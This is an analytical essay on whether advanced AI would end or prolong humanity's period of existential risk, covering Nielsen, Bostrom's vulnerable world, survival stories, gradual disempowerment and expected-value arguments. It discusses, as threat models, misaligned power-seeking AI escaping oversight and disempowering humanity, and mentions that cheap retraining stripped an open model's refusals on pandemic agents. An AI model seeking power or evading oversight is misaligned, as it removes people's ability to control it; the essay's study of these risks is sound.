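The essay places chess and go in the AI period. One reader disputed the chess example because a person can always play the move the computer recommends. The boundaries will be even harder to find in fields less clearly defined than chess.

A field can have up to two transitions, and different fields will reach them at different times. The important fields include AI research, alignment research, persuasion, military strategy and coordination between people. If ten such fields each went through two transitions, and each transition carried a 1% risk, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving all 20.

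The order in which AI capabilities arrive may matter more than their number. If AI helped people bargain before it automated AI research, they might agree to limit the power of AI systems. If it first became good at creating and spreading ideologies, one of those ideologies might persuade people that handing power to AI was virtuous.

These ideas predict several peaks of danger, not a constant risk. The number of important fields is limited, and *Cyborg Periods* suggests that people may be unable to change course once AI is clearly more powerful than they are. A longer and more complicated time of perils could still end. An argument for permanent danger would also have to claim that AI systems will keep replacing one another in dangerous ways after people have lost their influence. As a possible solution, the essay describes a "dominant coalition" strong enough to enforce safety, which would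 be close to a singleton. A lead in defensive technology would help only if it came early enough in the fields that mattered.

### The spread of destructive power

Nielsen's argument applies even if only one superintelligence is built and it is aligned. It could still add to what people know about the world, and Nielsen thinks deep knowledge is useful for harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and computing, but also to nuclear weapons.

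Developers can train an AI system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects such restrictions to be unstable. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies and many open-source developers will not accept the limits that suit a consumer product. Removing the limits may also be cheap. In an experiment Nielsen cites, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking to make pandemic agents.

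Few people would want to use a weapon that could kill everyone, but some have tried to bring about an apocalypse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

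The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person who could make such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it. If a thousand people can make it, the risk is about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century. If a million can, the risk is about 63% a year. So if Nielsen is right, risk will rise as powerful AI becomes cheaper, even if each system is no more dangerous than the last.

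Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will adapt, as it did to thousands of earlier inventions. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, companies could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and the police would have superintelligence too. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and democracy.

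Nielsen answers that institutions can adapt only if the danger grows slowly enough, and that defense can cost far more than attack. Starting a fire costs nothing, yet fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its GDP in 2014, including $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses. The country has learned to live with fire, which offers some reassurance. But it can tolerate some failures of protection because a fire destroys only a building or a town, while a defense against a weapon that kills everyone would have to work every time.

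The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence is going to control the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen agrees that alignment is necessary, but expects rivals to build their own systems unless one organization achieves "totalitarian dominance". The argument would therefore fail if a benign singleton took control, although Nielsen would rather strengthen governance and defenses outside the AI companies. It would also fail if defense had a lasting advantage over every weapon people could discover.

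### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether such a defense is possible depends on which technologies are physically possible. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is roughly that some possible technology would almost certainly devastate civilization if people developed it while the world was still organized as it is now. Nielsen uses a more extreme version in which the technology, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", is also cheap and easy to make.

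Nobody knows of such a recipe, but there are candidates. One is mirror bacteria, copies of existing bacteria in which every molecule is the mirror image of the original. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize them, so they could spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Another candidate is a simple way to make nuclear weapons. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said he knew of a method "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". The difficulty of obtaining the nuclear material has probably kept anyone from trying.

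A recipe for ruin either exists or does not, like the possible danger in Page's argument about superintelligence, so the hypothesis does not imply that every invention adds a new risk. Advanced AI would mainly speed up the discovery of any such recipe.

If people did find a recipe, however, they could not erase the knowledge of it. The risk would rise sharply and stay high as a state risk until society changed enough to contain it. Nielsen thinks the hypothesis is likely true, but describes an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely. Neither can prove their view, because the existing evidence is too remote from the question.

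Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing well enough to stop almost anyone from using the technology, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He concludes that a general ability to make such a world safe would require far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. If people could make the dangerous technology at home, the police might need to watch everyone all the time, and even that might not be enough. If one person in a billion tried to use it each year, there would be about eight attempts a year. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would leave about a 55% chance that at least one succeeded over a century. To hold that chance to 1%, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 80,000.

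A singleton with advanced AI might achieve this, but it would also give its rulers the means to establish a permanent tyranny. Some dangers have less drastic remedies. Many of the scientists who had been working toward mirror life publicly abandoned it and explained the risk in the journal *Science*. Voluntary restraint works as long as the research needs rare expertise, and advanced AI could remove that need. Good defenses would also reduce the need for surveillance, but a world with defenses against every recipe except one would still be vulnerable.

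### Whether AI safety can last

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
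- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. If each has a 50% chance of success when the earlier ones fail, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. This figure covers the whole period, so a protection counts as a success only if it lasts.

A ban would have to hold everywhere, and every country would have an economic reason to break it. Accidents have turned people against airships and nuclear power stations, but no such reaction has yet restrained a technology for a thousand years.

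The danger from AI may persist even if the first systems are harmless. If a superintelligence took no interest in people and left Earth, its developers would have no useful product, so they would build another system that they could put to work.

Oversight of AI has to be extremely reliable. To keep the cumulative risk below 5% for 3,000 years, the average risk must stay below about 0.17% per century, yet human monitors make mistakes and off switches can fail. AI could help improve the safeguards, but new capabilities might repeatedly outpace them. As long as powerful systems seem safe, developers also have a reason to build stronger ones, perhaps giving up a little control for a large gain in power. If this argument is right, risk will peak repeatedly, and there is no reason to expect the peaks to shrink.

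Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could themselves be dangerous under certain assumptions. They compare humanity to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Equipment that lets the climber go higher makes the fall worse. Similarly, safety measures might let AI become more powerful before it escapes control. This argument weakens if the risks at successive transitions have a finite sum, because AI is then not certain to escape control.

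In *Defending Alignment* (*Philosophy of AI*), Svarc replies that conflict between AI and people need not lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they do not always try to annihilate one another. A parent needs some money and influence to raise a child, but does not therefore want as much as possible. Likewise, an AI system might value power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, and might also value deferring to people or avoiding violence.

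Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point, but note that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, whereas humanity might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that over thousands of years, countries could also cause an extinction-level catastrophe. Svarc gives a good reason to lower the estimated risk of each transition, but doesn't show that the risk falls from one transition to the next. At a constant risk of 0.1% per transition, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them.

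In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that the four possibilities may leave out other ways to survive, so the method may overestimate the risk. For example, many superintelligent systems might exist at once, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this addition to their list. In their simplest model, having many superintelligences is safer than having one. If half of all such systems turn out to be aligned, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving in a world with only one, but in a world with many, the aligned half might bargain for half of the resources and keep humanity alive.

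But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment reduced their abilities. Misaligned systems might also be able to destroy humanity easily even while aligned systems opposed them. A truce with a permanent population of misaligned systems would have to hold year after year, so the danger would become a state risk.

Scalable oversight, in which developers use AI systems they already trust to test more capable ones, offers a better prospect of falling risk. The risks could shrink fast enough to have a finite sum if each generation makes checking the next more reliable, but not if every check has the same chance of failure. The argument for permanent safety depends on this improvement continuing for as long as new systems keep appearing, and evidence from current models bears only on the first few steps.

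A singleton could decide that AI was powerful enough, which would end the temptation to keep building. Aligned systems with a lasting advantage could also block dangerous newcomers, as Shulman expects. In either case, the enforcer would have to remain aligned.

### Danger without a decisive moment

The dangers discussed so far each involve an event that people could recognize, such as the release of a new system or the use of a weapon. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts such decisive risks with accumulative ones. Vredenburgh explains in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that accumulative risks gradually weaken the systems society depends on until a further shock causes collapse. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation by AI, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations.

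Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. After decades of deregulation, banks held less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Because the system as a whole still seemed sound, individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. Once reserves fell too low, a shock could spread from bank to bank.

A technical plateau would not necessarily end this kind of danger, since companies and governments could keep installing existing AI systems in more places. A serious accident might also come too late to serve as a warning. Ordinary caution would not be enough if decision-makers judged each new use separately, because uses that each bring a clear benefit and add very little risk could together be catastrophic.

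Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definition already covers slow destruction, because any AI that could lead to extinction over hundreds of years counts as extremely powerful. They also think a sensible decision-maker would consider how this year's development makes later development harder to stop. These are reasonable answers, but in the first they grant Vredenburgh's practical point that halting progress in AI would not make people safe if they were already using enough of it to weaken their institutions.

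Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because those institutions depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

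If AI became better and cheaper at nearly all of this work, firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. People might remain rich for a while through investments or government payments, but they would steadily lose influence over what the economy produced. Eventually, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy. Governments might resemble those funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

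Efforts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone choosing it or any single year looking like a catastrophe. If people's influence over important decisions shrank by 2% a year, they would lose half of it in about 34 years and 87% in a century. The risk would rise as automation spread, and the pressure to replace people would continue as long as AI was cheaper than human labor. Taxes on AI and rules requiring human oversight might help, but Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more they cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them.

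In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In the past, people have organized, resisted and changed the course of technologies. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. Such conflict could slow or reverse a decline in human influence, but it could also create new dangers.

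Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that strikes work because employers need workers, that protests work partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that automation weakens both. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing about the early stages, when people still have the power to resist, though they would have to notice the problem in time to use it.

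*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* instead replies that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. An aligned system might give them more effective control over their lives by solving problems they cannot. People might also respond as they began to lose influence. This reply is plausible if the systems serve people in general, but less reassuring if they faithfully serve companies and governments that no longer need anyone's cooperation.

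A lasting defensive advantage would do little against gradual disempowerment, because there may be no attacker. A singleton could end the competition that pushes firms and countries to replace people with AI. But a world government run by AI would have no foreign rivals and little need for its citizens, so it would have even less reason than present governments to listen to them. Such a government would remove the danger only if it aimed to keep people in control and kept that aim for as long as it lasted.

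## How probable the hypothesis is, and how probable it needs to be

People who decide how much to spend on AI safety have to act on a probability, because they cannot wait for proof that AI will end the danger or prolong it. Critics and defenders of the time-of-perils hypothesis disagree about how probable it is and how probable it needs to be for reducing risk to be overwhelmingly important.

### Eighteen premises

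In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard lists what someone might have to believe to accept the AI version of the argument in full, including its conclusion that reducing existential risk today is far more valuable than any other way of doing good. Bernard counts 18 premises in four groups:

- **High risk now (six premises).** It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically. Developers will have strong incentives to deploy them, and will find aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones. Some misaligned systems will seek power, and some of these will permanently disempower humanity. Other dangers are significant too, but will not kill everyone before aligned AI arrives.
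- **Much lower risk later (five).** Aligned AI will be able to solve the other existential risks and will eliminate the danger from misaligned AI. It will stay aligned indefinitely, bad actors will never control it, and no unknown danger will destroy humanity.
- **A large and good future (five).** Aligned AI will create a great deal of value. Human lives will be good, and the lives of animals and digital minds will not be too bad. Humanity will not meet aliens, who might destroy it or might have filled the same space just as well.
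- **A moral framework (two).** Value adds up across lives, and a life does not matter much less because it comes later.

Only the first two groups concern how long the danger will last. Someone could accept all 11 premises in those groups and still reject the conclusion, for example because they expect a civilization that spreads through the galaxy to take factory farming with it.

When a reader asked which premises were weakest, Bernard pointed to the second group. AI would have to come close to eliminating the other risks, which is much harder than reducing them. It might predict a supervolcanic eruption or soften its effects without being able to prevent it, and Bernard expects wars between great powers to be even harder to prevent. Developers might also have to accept a less capable system to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to deal with the other risks.

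Nobody knows how large an advantage an aligned system would need in order to block misaligned ones, or whether people would accept the loss of freedom that its protection might require. Bernard cites *AGI and Lock-in* on whether a system could stay aligned indefinitely, and calls for much more research on that question.

The bad actors could be terrorists, or people who want a larger share of the world's wealth. Bernard adds the less obvious case of rulers who govern kindly but have no interest in settling space, and so might forfeit most of the value expected under the argument.

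Bernard thinks the least plausible premise in the group is that there are no unknown dangers, but doesn't know how to turn that doubt into a number.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, someone who gave each a 50% chance would have to give the whole argument a 0.00038% chance, or about one in 260,000. At 75% each, the result would be 0.56%. The table gives the same calculation for smaller sets of premises.

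| Premises that must all be true | 50% each | 75% each | 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.00038% | 0.56% | 15% |
| The 11 on high risk now and low risk later | 0.05% | 4.2% | 31% |
| The 5 on low risk later | 3.1% | 24% | 59% |
| Four broad claims, one for each group | 6% | 32% | 66% |

Bernard offers the figures for 18 premises only as an illustration and tells readers that the numbers "should mean little" to them. One reason is that the premises are correlated. If AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks, it is probably also capable enough to stop misaligned AI. If the five premises about later risk were either all true or all false, their joint probability at 50% each would be 50%, instead of the 3.1% they would have if independent.

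Some premises may also be unnecessary. A reader, Michael St. Jules, pointed out that the argument works even if AI is the only serious danger, and Bernard agreed. The moral premises are also less demanding than they look. Someone who valued each future life at 1% of a present one could still conclude that the future matters enormously, because there could be so many future lives.

Bernard also warns of the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone makes a claim look improbable by dividing it into many steps. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and people who forget this tend to set the later probabilities too low. The result also depends on the number of steps. If every step has a 50% chance, the same claim has a probability of about 6% when divided into four steps and about one in 260,000 when divided into 18.

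Bernard doesn't defend a specific credence in this version of the argument, but he thinks a low one is reasonable. In his view, anyone who relied on this argument alone to justify work on existential risk would have to base their decisions on a probability below 1%.

### What a modest credence is worth

The safety program from the earlier example cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. By the value formula, it is worth 20,000*v* if the danger ends after this century and later risk is one in a million per century. It is worth 0.1*v* if risk stays at 20%. Someone who gives lasting safety a 10% chance and constant danger a 90% chance should value the program at

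0.1 × 20,000*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v* ≈ 2,000*v*

The 90% contributes almost nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for other credences and other levels of later risk, again in units of *v*.

| Credence that risk falls after this century | Later risk 1% per century | 0.01% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 |
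| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last column, the possibility of safety and the possibility of constant danger contribute equally when the credence in safety is about one in 200,000. Bernard's illustration with 18 premises at 50% falls just below that level, while the one at 75% would still make the program worth over 100*v*. (The comparison is loose, because some of Bernard's premises would make the future worth far more than a million centuries like this one.)

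The calculation should average the values rather than the risks. A 10% chance that later risk is one in a million per century and a 90% chance that it is 20% average to a risk of 18% per century, and at that risk the program would be worth only 0.11*v*. Averaging the risks is wrong because it treats a small chance of a very long future as if it only made a short future slightly longer.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall applies the same reasoning to constant risks. The Stern Review's figure of 0.1% annual risk implies an average survival of 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high, which would imply 10,000 years or more. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of 0.018%, far closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

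Rendall thinks it is reasonable to put the probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. A reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%. Rendall answered that the figure was a subjective judgment, that 0.5% seemed clearly too low, and that 5–10% might not be high enough. The essay also quotes Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much uncertain, it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humans will or won't survive for a billion years.

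This is an appeal to modesty, which gives little guidance about how low a probability may go. Nearly everyone gives a lottery ticket less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and they aren't overconfident. Rendall's estimate is also broader than Bernard's. It covers a benign singleton, space settlement and unforeseen developments, any one of which would be enough, whereas Bernard examines one route through AI together with its moral assumptions. Someone could accept Rendall's 5% and still think there is less than a 1% chance that all 18 of Bernard's premises are true.

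Shulman goes further in the comment on *The discount rate is not zero* that lists the seven protections. He thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state, which would make its life expectancy almost as long "on a log scale" as if it were certain to reach one. If a robust civilization lasts a billion years, a 50% chance of becoming one gives a life expectancy of at least 500 million years. On a log scale where each step is a factor of ten, that is less than a third of a step below a billion, and even a 10% chance is only one step below.

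An average like this can mislead someone who wants to know what will probably happen. If humanity has a 10% chance of lasting a billion years and a 90% chance of dying out within a few centuries, its average life expectancy is 100 million years, even though it will probably die out far sooner. But comparing policies by expected value requires the average. Shulman says the critic's argument needs "99%+++" credence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. In the example with a later risk of one in a million, the critic would need about 99.9995% credence before the possibility of reaching safety mattered less to the average than the possibility of never reaching it.

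The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, finds it striking that academic critics of longtermism, including Thorstad, do not adequately consider model uncertainty, the possibility that their own model is wrong. This is a fair criticism of *High risk, low reward*, which calculates the value of reducing risk under one assumption at a time and does not average across them. It is a weaker objection to the paper's claim that astronomical value depends on a time of perils. When the program is worth 2,000*v*, more than 99.99% of that value comes from the 10% chance that risk will fall. Averaging therefore confirms that nearly all the value depends on the hypothesis, but it also shows that the value can be large even if people think the hypothesis is unlikely.

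In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025), a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog supposes that there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all. He also supposes that after an action prevents one catastrophe, humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving until it reaches safety. Together, these doubts reduce the value of the action by a factor of 100. The second supposition is a substantial concession, because in Thorstad's model a 10% chance of survival corresponds to about ten more centuries at 20% risk per century.

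Bentham's Bulldog thinks a factor of 100 hardly matters when some estimates of the future population reach 10⁵². Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of future people is 10⁴⁸. To avoid such enormous expected values, the probability of a large future would have to shrink as fast as its size grows, and anyone less than certain that it does will still find enormous expected value. One reader replied that in ordinary life expected payoffs often do fall as the offered rewards get larger.

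### Tarsney's calculation

Chappell prefers the treatment by Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, published in the journal *Synthese* in 2023. The paper contains the comparison of two $1 million grants whose threshold Thorstad recalculated for slower space settlement. Public health programs in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilization still exists 1,000 years from now. The value of this second grant is

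*p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ · *n*(*t*)] · e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the rise in that chance. The terms in square brackets give the value of civilization in each later year *t*: *v*ₑ is the yearly value on Earth, *v*ₛ the yearly value around each settled star, and *n*(*t*) the number of stars settled by then. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, that number grows roughly with the cube of time.

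The last term is the chance that the grant still makes a difference in year *t*. A later catastrophe can wipe out the grant's effect, and so can a species that replaces humanity. If humanity died out but another intelligent species evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, there would be a civilization anyway, so saving humanity would have mattered less. The variable *r* is the combined rate of both kinds of event.

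Tarsney deliberately chooses low values for most of the other quantities. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so *p* is 2 in 100 trillion. He also assumes that an average star supports 300 million people.

| Yearly rate *r* | Value of the existential risk grant relative to public health |
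|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 47 million |

The two grants are equally good when *r* is about 0.0135% per year, or 1.34% per century. Around that level, cutting *r* tenfold multiplies the value of the grant by about 10,000, because humanity gets more time and many more stars.

If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is far stricter, about 1.2 in 100 million per year, or roughly one in a million per century. This threshold depends heavily on the low value of *p*. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as Earth does today, any rate below about 0.6% a year would be enough.

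Nobody knows the true rate, so Tarsney uses the lowest probabilities he thinks one could assign without being overconfident. He gives large-scale space settlement at least a one-in-1,000 chance and, given settlement, gives a rate of no more than one in a million per year at least a one-in-1,000 chance. At those minimums, the combination has a one-in-a-million probability, but it alone makes the grant about 47 times as valuable as public health. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that each star could support 10²⁵ happy simulated lives, the factor rises to over 100 billion.

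A rate of one in a million per year is 0.01% per century, the level Ord assigns to natural risk. Tarsney's argument therefore needs only a one-in-1,000 credence in the kind of lasting safety that Thorstad considers poorly supported, though it also needs people to settle the stars. It makes no assumption about whether the next few centuries are unusually dangerous, because the model's far future begins in 1,000 years and *p* covers everything before then.

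These minimum credences are judgments too. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that some of them might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case the scenarios would contribute practically nothing. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that the evidence does not settle the matter. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people willing to maximize expected value even when that value depends on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". For everyone else, the case may depend on plausible but uncertain claims about the future.

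In May 2025, Mathers asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading longtermist had replied. Leonard Dung suggested that Tarsney's paper was the standard answer, although it is older than the posts Mathers had in mind. Dung added that the paper does not refute Thorstad's arguments but shows that longtermism can survive them, either by relying on tiny probabilities or under many plausible assumptions about the world.

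### Shedding zeros

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that almost every time he presents a paper, someone offers a version of this reply, asking whether they could accept his point and remain a longtermist. Longtermists often claim that their best projects are 10 or 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) better than the alternatives, so they can concede several orders of magnitude to any single objection. Thorstad's strategy is to win such concessions with one argument after another. He thinks the reply works for each objection in isolation but "can't just keep being repeated."

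In a written discussion, Thorstad gave the example of someone who starts with an advantage of 10¹⁵ and gives the time-of-perils hypothesis a credence of one in 100,000, which leaves an advantage of 10¹⁰. They lose another zero if their moral theory might be wrong, and another if the future they are preserving might be bad. On the podcast he imagined much larger concessions, of eight zeros for doubts about population and nine for doubts about the time of perils. Together these remove 17 zeros, two more than the 15 in the starting advantage.

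He is right that longtermists have to make all their concessions together. Multiplying the probabilities of Bernard's premises combines concessions in the same way. Eighteen premises at 50% each lower the expected value by more than five orders of magnitude, and 18 at 75% lower it by a little over two. But whether the remaining value is still large depends on the size of each concession. Rendall's 10% lowers it by only one order of magnitude. Bentham's Bulldog subtracts two for doubts about lasting safety and two more for doubts about whether humanity will fill the available space, and still has dozens left because the starting figure is so large.

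Concessions can also overlap. If AI ends the time of perils, it will probably also make it easier to create digital minds and settle space, so someone who has already lowered their estimate because of doubts about AI should not lower it again by the full amount for doubts about population. Thorstad treats these doubts as separate in his two large concessions.

The starting estimate of value matters just as much, and most of it comes from the expectation that people will settle space. In the example of the safety program, a lasting fall in risk to one in a million per century makes the program 200,000 times as valuable as it would be under constant danger. If civilization had to end when Earth becomes uninhabitable in 500 million years, even perfect safety until then would make the program only about a million times as valuable. Longtermists who expect people to stay on Earth at today's numbers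 therefore start with a relatively low estimate, and Thorstad's strategy could succeed against them with a few moderate doubts, whereas he needs several very large ones against someone who expects 10³⁰ people or more.

A reader of *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* noticed that the concessions also change the argument. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a vast number of future people. The new one is that there is a small chance of a vast number of future people, and that one of the dangerous technologies could remove all the other risks if people used it well. The reader thinks this version will appeal to fewer people, including funders, and to no one who doesn't believe in superintelligence.

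### Fanaticism

If longtermists keep accepting probabilities ten times lower and still find that their preferred option has the higher expected value, they may end up relying on a very small probability of an enormous payoff. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it prefers such a gamble to a certain benefit, however small the probability, as long as the payoff is large enough. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of securing a future with 10³⁰ lives. The gamble has an expected value of a trillion lives, a billion times that of the certain option, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

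Maximizing expected value is fanatical in this sense. Many people find that unacceptable, but theorists have not agreed on a replacement. A rule that ignores small probabilities needs a threshold, and people can divide any outcome into enough cases that each one's probability falls below it.

Tarsney proposes measuring the problem by removing the best and worst possible outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and finding how much probability must be removed before the other option looks better. With his cautious assumptions, this threshold might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less for a $1 million grant. Someone who thinks the grant does more good, and that settlement and very low risk are each more likely than not, might get 10⁻⁸ or more. He says these figures are only suggestive.

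An action's chance of securing a very long future depends on both the chance that the hypothesis is true and the chance that the action makes the difference. In the example of the safety program, the program has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe and the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, so the program has a one-in-500 chance of securing a very long future. People buy insurance against less likely events. A donor who pays for a tiny part of the program has a far smaller chance of making the difference, just as a single voter rarely decides an election. The charge of fanaticism is weak against the whole program if the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, but it would be much stronger if that chance were one in a million.

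Tarsney has also developed a rule that sometimes permits people to ignore small probabilities. The more uncertain they are about sources of value that their choice cannot affect, the less often the rule permits this. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that even people who use the rule must prioritize existential risk when doing so maximizes expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

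Infinite payoffs make the problem worse. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any chance of creating infinite value makes the expected value of survival infinite. A reader replied that every possible action leaves some chance of infinite value, so all of them would have infinite expected value and the calculation could no longer rank them. *High risk, low reward* adds in a footnote that people can only reach a finite region of space, so they may be unable to create infinite value.

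Another way to avoid relying on tiny credences is to choose a danger that scientists can measure. Philip Trammell, replying to Mathers, defends an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that donations to asteroid monitoring do more than twice as much good in the long term as the best global health charity does in the short term. He argues that this alone shows that donors should look to the long term, whatever they think about AI. Another commenter objected that longtermists mostly fund other things, above all AI safety, and that evidence about asteroids does not support those choices. A third pointed out that if AI is as dangerous as most longtermists believe, asteroid monitoring protects a much shorter future. This is Thorstad's point about background risk, and it shows that the argument still depends on assumptions about AI even when the danger chosen is well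 measured.

### Whether averting extinction only postpones it

The calculations so far assume that if an action prevents a catastrophe this century, humanity's later prospects are the same as they would have been anyway. Vasco Grilo questions this in a reply to Mathers. Longtermists often calculate the value of the future by multiplying the chance of reaching existential safety by the value of what follows. Grilo knows of no model showing how a lower near-term risk of extinction translates into a higher chance of reaching safety, and he writes that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026.

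A world that needs rescuing may be more dangerous than average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is robust, with no existential risk, and a 50% chance that it is fragile, with a 40% risk in every century. The average risk this century is 20%, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely. A program that cuts this century's risk by a tenth helps only if the world is fragile, where it lowers the risk from 40% to 36%. Each catastrophe it prevents gains 2.5 centuries on average, so the program is worth 0.05*v*. If later safety were instead independent of the danger this century, and had a 50% chance of bringing the risk down to one in a million per century, the same program would be worth 10,000*v*.

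Grilo's objection is therefore more damaging than doubts about the hypothesis itself. Someone can be confident that humanity will probably have a long and safe future and still have no reason to think their own efforts will bring it about.

How far the objection applies to AI depends on what the action does. If developers learn nothing more about controlling a dangerous system during a one-year delay, the delay only postpones the catastrophe by a year. A method that reliably aligned the first superintelligence might do much more, because on the view that aligned AI ends the danger, it would both prevent the catastrophe and bring the protection. People who expect repeated AI transitions would answer that the next system may be just as dangerous even if the first is aligned. Defenders of the mixture calculation need a reasonable probability that aligned AI ends the danger, and the calculation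 itself provides no support for that probability.

### If alignment will probably fail

JWS, another commenter on Mathers, sees a tension in the views of people who work on AI risk and are very pessimistic about alignment. Their best reason for expecting a safe future is aligned superintelligence, but they think developers will probably fail to build it. JWS asks why the longtermists among them do not leave technical safety research and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation instead.

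Pessimism about this century is not enough to justify that conclusion. If the danger is brief and later risk is one in a million per century, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth 10,000*v*, whether the chance rises from 80% to 81% or from 5% to 6%. The relevant question for a pessimist is whether research can still raise the chance by that much.

The reason for the pessimism matters more. Some people expect failure because companies are competing to build AI too quickly. They can consistently believe in a brief time of perils, because a more careful world might solve the problem once and stay safe afterwards. Others expect failure because they think alignment is fragile in any very capable system. That belief also counts against Bernard's premise that aligned AI would stay aligned indefinitely. If every new generation of AI had a 90% chance of going wrong, humanity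 would have only a 1% chance of surviving two of them, and there would be no safe period to reach. JWS's question is a good one for people who hold this second view.

### The number that would decide it

Settling the disagreement requires estimating how likely humanity is to reach lasting safety if a particular action prevents a catastrophe. The left-hand column of the table of credences must give this probability for the table to guide a decision. Suppose that lasting safety means a risk of one in a million per century. The safety program is then worth 2,000*v* if the probability is 10%, about 100*v* if it is 0.5%, and about 1*v* if it is one in 20,000.

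Thorstad would be right to deny that the program has astronomical value if the chance were near the bottom of this range, and his critics would be right if it were near the top. In between, the answer depends partly on what counts as "overwhelmingly valuable". Bernard acknowledges that the term has no precise definition in this debate, and a program worth 100 centuries of human life might or might not qualify. The program's value also depends on the level of later risk. If the lowest risk humanity can hope for is 1% per century, even a 50% chance of reaching it makes the program worth only about one century.

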